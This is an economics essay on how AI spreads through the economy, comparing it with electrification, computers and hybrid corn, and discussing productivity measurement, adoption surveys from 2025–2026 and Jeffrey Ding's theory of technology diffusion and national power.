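During the reorganisation, measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. But if the new procedures are worth the 5 units of lost output, the firm has produced 95 units of goods and an asset worth 5, so it is as productive as before. A year later, measured productivity jumps by almost 12 per cent, from 0.95 to 1.06. Because the measured inputs have not changed, statisticians record the whole jump as an unexplained gain in efficiency. Accounts that counted the new procedures as an asset would show output rising by 6 per cent, with the extra 6 units coming from those procedures.

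In Helpman and Trajtenberg's two-phase growth model, output also falls before it rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that part of the fall is a measurement error, because the economy is building up assets that nobody records. The error disappears in the long run, once companies invest in these assets at a steady rate and the unrecorded output and unrecorded capital offset each other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the size of these hidden assets. If investors value a company at more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, some of the difference may reflect its procedures and skills. By this method, they found that US total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. Most of the effect came from software. The effect of AI was still small then, but growing.

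The method depends on investors being right. A high share price can also mean that a company faces little competition, or that investors are too optimistic. Applied to AI companies during a boom, the method could count part of a bubble as useful capital.

A more basic difficulty with using the J-curve to interpret weak productivity figures is that the firm in the example looks, in its second year, exactly like one that has wasted 5 per cent of its labour on a project that will never work. David made a similar point about transitions in general, warning that some of the money goes into "blind alleys" and that nothing guarantees a gain at the end. A slump is therefore evidence for the J-curve only if there is separate evidence that companies are building something useful.

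### What the 2025 essay takes from David

Kapoor and Narayanan use David's history as their main example of how slowly a general-purpose technology spreads. They say his version of Solow's remark held for "nearly 40 years" after Edison's first central generating station. They also adopt his explanation that the delay was more than inertia, because factory owners who electrified at first saw little gain in efficiency. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

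Kapoor and Narayanan add that companies had to change more than their buildings. They needed new ways to organise work and control production, which they could develop only through experiments in many industries. Workers had more autonomy, so employers had to hire and train them differently. Narayanan's World Bank slides cover this in one line, which gives the electrification of factories as the historical analogy for changes to organisations and business models. *AI as Normal Technology* thus uses David mainly to argue that organisations adapt slowly, so a technology that depends on their adapting will spread slowly.

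This is a fair summary of half of David's work, but the other half gets little attention. David and Wright thought that the productivity surge of the 1920s also depended on cheaper power from utilities, higher wages and favourable conditions for investment. Those causes had little to do with how fast managers could learn. If they had come together in 1905, the delay might have been much shorter, and without them it might have lasted longer. The forty-year delay happened in the United States between about 1880 and 1920, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also depends on the claim that the slowest part of that process will be slow again.

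*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states most directly that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Its example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm from failing to modernise. The example shows that an institution can put off a useful change for decades. It is a weaker guide to the average company, which can lose its customers to a faster competitor.

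### Does the comparison hold for software?

One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI does not need new buildings. To adopt unit drive, a manufacturer had to buy dozens of motors, wire the factory and often move to a new one. A company can usually start using an AI system by opening an account and reaching it over the internet on computers it already has. Several of the obstacles that Devine and Damron describe, such as the distance to a power plant and the cost of scrapping a working engine, have no close equivalent for most users of AI.

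Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated this objection. They reply that adoption means using software, and that releasing it is only the first step. Even if a company releases an AI product free to everyone at once, people need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. They add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn how to apply their systems separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation.

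The history of computers supports the view that AI is a normal technology. Like AI, personal computers did not require new factories, and companies could put them on existing desks. David explains that they did little for productivity at first because they were general tools that helped individuals write documents, make charts and analyse figures. They displaced more specialised systems that companies might have used to redesign the work of whole departments. Companies began with whatever was easiest to organise, which David thought was often sensible, but this left the structure of work much as it was. Many even used personal computers as simple terminals for their old mainframes. A chatbot similarly leaves the structure of work much as it was when an office worker uses it to write the same reports for the same manager.

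The IMF finds that all three of the usual historical examples involved reorganisation. Steam power meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant changing production lines, and information technology meant changing how companies ran their administration. The computer is the most useful precedent for AI because much of what it changed was office work.

David also defended his comparison against economists who thought computers were spreading far too fast for the dynamo to be a guide. He replied that they were comparing the wrong things. Between 1899 and 1914, the power of the motors that ran individual tools and machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year as a share of all mechanical power in US manufacturing. Between 1979 and 1997, the services of computers grew by an estimated 26.4 per cent a year as a share of the services of all business equipment. The two rates are so close partly by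 luck, since the last years of the computer series are extrapolated. But they show that computers were still a small part of the economy's equipment when Solow made his remark, which is another reason their effects were hard to see.

David's argument about prices is weaker for AI. He cited estimates that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993, not much faster than the 7.0 per cent a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. The price of computing on graphics chips, which AI relies on, has fallen much faster. If many factories put off electrification because power was expensive, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue, users of AI have less reason to wait.

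Forty years is therefore probably too long as a central estimate for AI, because it includes delays that AI mostly avoids. It is hard to say how much shorter the delay should be. Industries near hydropower began to reorganise within ten years, while computers took several decades to show large gains even though companies did not have to rebuild around them. AI developers have also started to send engineers to customers, as Detroit Edison did. According to the September guide, OpenAI's engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as advice about pesticides. This may shorten the delay, as the utilities' engineers helped to do in the 1910s, but the need for such engineers is a sign that customers can't easily make the change alone.

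### Is the same gap visible now?

Narayanan's slides include a rough estimate of how much early use of generative AI could have raised US labour productivity. Workers used it for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their hours, which would imply a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. A gain at the low end would be undetectable in national statistics. One at the high end would be worth having but hard to separate from everything else that moves productivity from year to year. Like the computers Solow wrote about in 1987, AI could be helping its users and still have little effect on national productivity.

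Surveys of companies give a similar impression. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is limited evidence, because the figure doesn't measure the size of the effects and could stay the same while those companies' gains grew. Productivity can also rise with little effect on profit if all the firms in an industry become more efficient and compete on price, since their customers may then get most of the benefit.

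The best evidence comes from software development, where AI has changed daily work the most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with the help of AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share of changes the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was apparently no worse than the rest. But a pull request is only a step towards a product, and a firm that sets a target for pull requests may get more of them without getting twice as much useful software.

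According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. One would expect this kind of gap from David's history. Besides the backlog in checking code that Kapoor described, someone still has to decide what to build and persuade people to use it.

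A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a release takes 36 hours of writing code and 64 hours of other work. If AI makes people write code 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 per cent, the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77 hours instead of 100. The same team can then produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only 56 per cent more, because the other 64 hours would remain.

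On the other hand, a 30 per cent rise in releases within a few years is a large effect. Output per hour in American manufacturing took twenty years, from 1899 to 1919, to rise by 28 per cent, and electricity caused only part of that rise. The two figures measure different things, and releases that few people download may add little to the economy. But software companies have clearly passed the stage at which factories had installed electric motors without increasing their output.

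What happens next depends mostly on the other 64 hours. Companies can reduce them by reorganising how they review and test code, and this reorganisation is the slow process that David described. They can also give more of the reviewing and testing to AI. That would be new, because electric motors could not help anyone decide where to put the lathes they drove.

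## How do new technologies spread, and how is the speed measured?

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most people, so its effect on the whole economy depends on how quickly others adopt it. Economists usually trace the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion to Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist of the first half of the twentieth century. In his account, an entrepreneur first puts an invention to commercial use (innovation), and imitators then spread it (diffusion). Schumpeter thought an invention had no economic importance until someone put it into practice, and Kapoor and Narayanan start from the same idea.

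Sociologists later studied how the imitators decide. In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan of Iowa State University wanted to know how farmers had come to plant hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing specially bred lines. He had his research assistant, Neal Gross, interview 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that the seed had left the experimental stage in about 1927, and that almost every farmer in Iowa was using it a little over ten years later. Farmers mostly heard about it from salesmen, but their neighbours persuaded them to try it. Few farmers adopted it each year at first, then many did, then few again. A graph of new adopters per year is therefore shaped like a bell, and a graph of the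 running total is shaped like a stretched S.

### The logistic curve

The economist Zvi Griliches fitted a formula to this S-shape. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used the logistic curve:

*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling where that share levels off. *b* determines how steep the curve is, and *a* moves it earlier or later. Growth is proportional to *P* × (*K* − *P*), so it is slow at first because *P* is small, and slow at the end because little land is left to convert.

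The time that an area takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling depends only on *b*. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*P* / (*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*, so the left side rises by *b* each year. The ratio *P* / (*K* − *P*) is 1/9 at 10 per cent of the ceiling and 9 at 90 per cent, so its logarithm rises from about −2.2 to about 2.2. This rise of about 4.4 takes about 4.4/*b* years.

Griliches estimated the curve for 31 states, including these three.

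| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | About 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Tennessee | About 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Alabama | About 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Profit explained much of the difference in speed. As Griliches (1960) wrote in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. A 15 per cent improvement added 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 on land that produced 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. Griliches added that people notice a large difference sooner than a small one, so a more profitable seed convinced farmers sooner.

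Profit also helped to explain the ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use levelled off at about 30 to 60 per cent because hybrid seed was not profitable on the poorer land.

The starting dates depended mostly on seed producers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s, so Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow. Likewise, a hospital that doesn't use AI may be waiting for someone to develop a suitable product, rather than being slow to adopt one that exists.

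Griliches called the curve a "summary device" and was later "not entirely happy" with a formula in which time itself drives adoption. If the price of seed doubled, the formula would not reflect the change until someone estimated *b* and *K* again. The curve therefore describes a finished process better than it forecasts one that has just begun.

### Information and learning

In 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers combined the results of hundreds of studies into a general theory of diffusion. In the 1983 edition of his book, *Diffusion of innovations*, he described diffusion as a social process in which people share their opinions of a new idea. People don't know at first whether the idea is better than what they already do, so they look for information, often from people like themselves. Rogers named five attributes of an innovation that affect how fast it spreads.

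- Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it replaces. This can include status as well as money.
- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, needs and existing habits.
- Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard it is to understand and use.
- Trialability is how easily people can test it on a small scale.
- Observability is how easily other people can see the results.

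Hybrid corn was easy to try because a farmer could start with one field, and almost nobody in Iowa planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time. Chatbots are even easier to try, but the results can be harder for others to observe. A farmer could see a neighbour's corn over the fence, while an office worker may not know that a colleague used AI to write a good report.

Rogers also sorted adopters into five categories by cutting the bell curve at points set by the standard deviation, which measures how widely adoption dates are spread around their average. The last column below shows where the cuts would fall if farmers adopted a seed in 1937 on average, with a standard deviation of two years.

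| Category | Share of adopters | Time of adoption | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than 2 standard deviations before the average | Before 1933 |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 1 to 2 before | 1933–35 |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to 1 before | 1935–37 |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to 1 after | 1937–39 |
| Laggards | 16% | More than 1 after | After 1939 |

The percentages follow from the shape of the curve, so every innovation has 16 per cent laggards by definition, however quickly it spreads. The categories also cover only people who eventually adopt, which makes them hard to use while a technology is still spreading. If a quarter of companies use AI, the newest users belong to the early majority if all companies eventually adopt it, but are near the end of the late majority if only 30 per cent ever do.

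Griliches had tried some of the sociologists' variables, such as standards of living, and found that they did not explain why some states adopted faster than others. He thought that differences in personality and education affected which farmers adopted first but mostly cancelled out across a region. He also admitted that the two accounts were hard to separate, because poor farmers tended to live where corn grew poorly. The accounts disagree less than they seem to, since profit gave farmers a reason to switch, but they also had to find out that the profit was real.

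Rogers said that most research in his own field, the diffusion of innovations, had a "pro-innovation bias", an unstated assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly, without rejecting or changing it. Organisations that promoted innovations paid for much of the research, and successful innovations were easier to study because they left a record. The field had also started with hybrid corn, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in Ryan and Gross's study. Most innovations are not that good, and Rogers thought people often had sensible reasons to refuse them.

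This warning applies to the history behind the view of AI as a normal technology. Electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded, so their histories can show how long a successful technology took to spread but not how likely a new one is to succeed. The warning also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should promote diffusion, since some organisations that avoid AI may be right to do so.

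### Adoption lags and intensity of use

Hybrid corn shows how much a measured speed depends on the starting point. The geneticist G. H. Shull proposed crossing pure lines of corn in 1908. In 1918 Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed, and the first company devoted to it opened in 1926. In Iowa, hybrids covered 6 per cent of corn land in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. The change took 32 years from Shull's proposal, 14 years from the first company, or 5 years from when farmers began to adopt hybrids in large numbers.

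*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured how long countries took to adopt a technology after its invention. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries, the average lag was 45 years. A later World Intellectual Property Organization study, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covered 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Both studies found that the lag had become shorter over time.

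These averages support a forecast of decades for AI less than they seem to, because they include many countries that adopted long after the leaders and don't measure how long a technology takes to change the economy of a country that already has it. The downward trend also suggests that the average for old technologies is too long to apply to a new one.

Counting adopters leaves out how intensively each one uses the technology. A household with one light bulb and one with an electric cooker, heater and washing machine both count as users of electricity. *How do new technologies diffuse* reports that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

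When Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured intensity of use in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, they found that technologies no longer followed the logistic curve. This is probably because the share of households with electricity can't exceed 100 per cent, but the amount each household uses has no obvious ceiling. Rogers had noticed a related gap in his own field, where researchers had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to what people did afterwards.

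### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted this theory by splitting development into two stages, methods and products, and diffusion into two more, early adoption and adaptation. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption follows a different logic from technical progress because it depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

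The division between methods and products is meant to explain why impressive test results can have little practical effect. In the slides' example, AI passes the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A product has to do lawyers' actual work reliably. Developing one resembles the work of the corn breeders, who had a general method by 1918 but still had to produce a hybrid for each region.

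Early adoption is more predictable than adaptation. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, users tend to change their habits slowly but predictably, while reforms to institutions are much less certain because many people have to agree on them. The logistic curve is better suited to early adoption, in which people learn to use a tool one after another, than to a new law, which may take effect for everyone at once or never pass.

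The stages also affect each other. In the slides, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. They give the example of self-driving cars, which developers needed decades to make work on real roads. This limit is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers and a system can practise without customers.

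### Deployment and diffusion

The argument over how fast AI is spreading began with figures like those in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August 2024 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 39 per cent used generative AI. Among workers, 24 per cent had used it for their jobs in the previous week, and nearly one in nine used it every workday. They concluded that generative AI was spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had.

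Narayanan's slides compare the first of these figures, rounded to 40 per cent, with the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours in which people used generative AI. In a 40-hour week, that is between 12 and 84 minutes for the average worker, including those who did not use AI at all. If the 24 per cent who had used it that week accounted for all the hours, they spent between 50 minutes and almost six hours on it on average. A minority may therefore already have been using AI a good deal, despite the low overall average.

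A revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent of work hours. It also compared the technologies more carefully, counting the years from each one's first mass-market product. On that basis, use of generative AI at work had grown about as fast as use of the personal computer, though overall use had grown faster. Personal computers took a long time to raise productivity, so equally fast adoption at work is no reason to expect AI to raise it quickly.

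A widely shared chart showed that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison is unfair. Social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads later disappointed. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

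The guide's rule is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people access to a new feature in a day, but the effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

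Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is sound, but their example of the thinking models can also support the opposite conclusion. By their account, use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. The obstacle was a menu that most people ignored, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product update. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore much easier to remove than an organisation's habits.

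Narayanan and Kapoor do think instant deployment has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel much faster. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become cheaper, and they learned gradually as connections and websites improved. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the increase in speed, and its size is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

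### The figures for 2026

The best record of AI use by US companies comes from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. Comparing figures from before and after the new wording therefore exaggerates the growth in AI use.

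On the new question, the share was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that it was about a quarter by December 2026. Large companies are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October figures that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

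Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business survey with one of individual workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

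| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Firms whose executives answered the four-country survey | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The US figures in the table all date from around the end of 2025, so the choice of unit alone can more than double the apparent rate of adoption. For the third quarter of 2026, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day.

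Griliches's formula gives a rough idea of the speed. If all firms eventually use AI, the rise from 3.7 to 10 per cent on the old Census question implies a *b* of about 0.5, and the rise from 18 to 25 per cent on the new question implies about 0.4. At those rates, AI would take 9 to 11 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of firms, close to the speed of hybrid corn in Alabama. Damron's figures for the electrification of North Carolina textile mills imply a *b* of about 0.22, or 20 years for the same rise. By this count, AI is spreading through companies about twice as fast as electricity spread through those mills.

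This calculation has two problems. The first is that it depends on the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually use AI, which nobody knows yet. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, 90 per cent of firms will use AI by about 2034. If it is 50 per cent, the same recent growth would bring the share to 45 per cent by about 2030, after which it would hardly rise. The second problem is that a mill had to buy and install motors before it counted as electrified, while a company counts as an AI user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks.

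AI is at a much earlier stage of diffusion when measured by how intensively people use it. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 20 per cent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the rate exceeded 70 per cent in only one occupation in six, and in no individual task. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues questioned used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

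AI should offer similar benefits to workers who do the same task, so the differences in their use of it fit Rogers's account better than a simple account based on profit. Bick and colleagues found signs that people learn to use AI where its value is obvious and then apply it elsewhere. Workers with more experience used it for more tasks, and people whose jobs included tasks suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. If this explanation is right, people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. But clerical workers used AI less than its technical abilities would predict, perhaps because they have limited computer skills or face privacy rules that practice alone will not change.

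Companies have also become good at predicting their own adoption of AI. According to TechInformed, slightly over 20 per cent expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023 companies had expected much faster growth than they achieved. The recent accuracy supports the view that user behaviour changes predictably, at least over six months.

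Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, argued in a November 2026 talk to historians that people were adopting generative AI in a "totally normal" way. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel 2026) drew on Rogers and other sociologists to describe adoption as the spread of information followed by learning. Hype encourages people to experiment, influential early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is clearly useful. They then keep using it only if it works for them. Vinsel added that when managers force employees to use a tool, it is the managers who decide to adopt it. This is a good description of how people adopt AI, but it doesn't establish how quickly they will, since the same process took about four years for hybrid corn in Iowa and thirteen in Tennessee.

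### The case that AI is spreading unusually fast

The best evidence for unusual speed is ChatGPT's use around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its start. But by July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, about 10 per cent of the world's adults, according to a paper by Deming, OpenAI's chief economist Ronnie Chatterji and others, who wrote in a passage quoted by National Review that this speed of global diffusion "has no precedent". The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor saw was therefore temporary.

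These people also used ChatGPT regularly, sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that Google took eight years to reach a billion daily searches, while ChatGPT reached a billion daily messages in less than two. That comparison overstates ChatGPT's relative speed, because far fewer people were online when Google started. But this difference is also a real cause of the speed, since AI spreads over networks and devices that were not yet in place for earlier technologies. This fits Comin and Hobijn's finding that newer technologies spread faster.

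AI may also improve unusually quickly while people are adopting it. In Griliches's account, a more profitable technology has a steeper curve and a higher ceiling. Better hybrids raised the ceiling for corn over many years, but AI companies release better models several times a year. Each release can make AI worthwhile for people who had tried an earlier version and given up. Forecasts that assume a fixed *b* and *K* leave out these improvements and could greatly underestimate how fast AI will spread.

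Work hours may become a misleading measure as well. The surveys ask how long people use AI, which made sense when a person had to type each question and read each answer. A programmer can now spend ten minutes describing a task to an AI agent that then works on it for hours, and a survey would record only the ten minutes. As more people use AI this way, researchers will have to judge how intensively they use it by measuring how much finished work it produces.

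## How did the spread of technology become a theory of national power?

Countries adopt the same technology at different speeds. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that these differences help determine which country becomes the leading economic power. He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he began studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI, and kept finding evidence against the standard account of how technology makes a country powerful. He developed his alternative in a doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and then in the 2024 book that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

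The standard account of how technology makes a country powerful is leading-sector theory. A breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. The country that dominates innovation in that industry makes the best goods, so it earns monopoly profits and becomes richer than its rivals. Those profits shrink once other countries learn to copy the goods, so most of the gain should come early. According to a book review published by the IMF (2024), influential historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, popularised the theory.

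A government that believes this theory will pay for advanced research, train the best experts and try to stop its secrets from leaking abroad. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding said that both the United States and China were approaching AI this way.

### Growth from spreading a technology

In a 2024 podcast interview, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding said that no single country would have all the leading firms in a field as broad as electricity or AI. He thinks a country gains a lasting advantage by applying the technology more widely than others do.

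| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the effect on national power arrives | Early, while the new industry is growing fast | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
| Where the advantage comes from | Inventing first and keeping a monopoly | Spreading a general-purpose technology faster and more widely than rivals |
| Where growth takes place | Mainly in a few new industries | Across much of the economy |
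| Which institutions matter most | Advanced research centres and training for top experts | Training for large numbers of engineers, and links between universities and industry |

Ding calls the institutions in his version "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training systems that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. He writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Each industry needs people who can adapt the technology to its own work, but at first only a few specialists know how. A new engineering discipline then turns their knowledge into standard methods that ordinary students can learn, which makes the technology easier to adopt elsewhere. Mechanical engineering did this for machinery, electrical engineering for electricity and computer science for computers.

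Small differences in growth rates become large differences in output if they last. If two countries start with the same output per worker, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent because it applies a new technology more widely, the second will be about 22 per cent ahead after twenty years. In another interview, ChinaTalk's *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said that economic power is the most "fungible" kind, meaning that a country can convert it into other kinds, such as military strength and prestige.

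### Three industrial revolutions

Leading-sector theory explains Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution by its cotton industry, which grew quickly and exported heavily. Ding gives more credit to the slower spread of iron machinery. In the late 1700s British ironmakers began using Cort's puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap and widely available. Iron goods were not a large share of exports and did not bring Britain large monopoly profits. Puddling had its main effect on growth only from about 1815, after it had led to precision machining and many industries had begun using iron machines.

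Ding also found that Britain had no clear lead in inventors, since France was producing many of the major breakthroughs. Britain's advantage was that more of its people understood applied mechanics, which mechanics' institutes taught in evening lectures. Trade associations also connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, according to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews to which Ding replied.

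Germany led in chemicals during the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, but the United States became the foremost economy. A theory based on leading sectors would have predicted Germany. Ding attributes the American success to interchangeable manufacturing, in which machine tools make parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product. American companies used this method for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, though they had no clear lead in the tools themselves. Britain, France and Germany also built very sophisticated machine tools and were stronger in science, and the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates.

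Britain trained too few engineers, while Germany trained many but taught them mostly theory and did little to connect them with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act created public universities in every state, partly to teach the "mechanical arts". By Ding's count, the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers. The Franklin Institute, a private centre in Philadelphia, also trained mechanical engineers and formed partnerships with public bodies. American engineers agreed on standard methods sooner than German ones did, so solutions spread more easily from one industry to others.

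Japan in the 1980s seemed a clear case of a country rising through leading sectors. It had won large shares of the world market in consumer electronics, cars and important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned that this economic strength would eventually become military power, and a poll found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security. Japan's productivity had risen from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 or 10 per cent of it, but the country stopped catching up in the 1990s.

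Ding points out that Japan made excellent electronics but was slower than the United States to use computers throughout its economy, especially in services. It also trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, while each American university could design its own computer science courses. The United States also attracted far more foreign students and engineers than Japan did.

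Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the roundtable's reviewers, think the Japanese case strongly supports Ding because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leader that never happened. The case is certainly a failure for that theory, but it is weaker evidence for Ding's own, since Japan might have stalled for other reasons, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed.

### How well does the evidence support the theory?

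Ding worked out his theory while studying these industrial revolutions, so they are a weaker test of it than cases he had not yet seen. There are also only three, and the countries differed in much more than how they trained engineers. In his thesis, Ding considers two other explanations for each case. One is that foreign threats push governments to develop technology, and the other is that different kinds of capitalism suit different kinds of innovation. He concludes that the spread of general-purpose technologies explains the outcomes better than leading sectors do.

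The book has a statistical chapter that the thesis did not. According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, Ding wanted to explore whether the theory also holds beyond the great powers. The chapter examines how skill infrastructure for software engineering relates to computerisation, the spread of computers through an economy, in a larger group of countries. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, writes in the roundtable that the book's quantitative and historical evidence both support its argument. But the statistical chapter covers only computers, and only the theory's link from skills to the spread of a technology. Only the historical cases deal with the next link, from that spread to a change in which country leads.

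Ding's choice of technologies raises another difficulty. He told EIG that the three usual examples of a general-purpose technology are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which match the three industrial revolutions. But he explains the first revolution mainly by iron machinery and the second by interchangeable parts. He has a good reason for the second choice, since American factories saw their large gains from electricity only in the 1920s, too late to explain much of a rise that took place before 1914. But he could make that choice only because he already knew when the gains had come.

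Drezner's main objection is that the theory works only in hindsight. If nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, he writes, separating it from a leading sector is "a distinction without a difference". Ding accepts that forecasts are uncertain, and often mentions nanotechnology, which people expected twenty years ago to transform the economy. But he replies that patents can give an early indication of which technologies are general-purpose. The economist Sergio Petralia counts how many classes of technology appear among the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. Ding told EIG that patents citing machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology.

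This reply is only partly convincing. In Moser and Nicholas's study of patent citations, electricity did poorly and ranked behind chemicals, the industry that Ding thinks people overrate. Petralia's method may avoid some of this problem, because inventors can mention electricity without citing an electrical patent. The objection matters less for AI than it did in 2022, since people in so many occupations now use AI.

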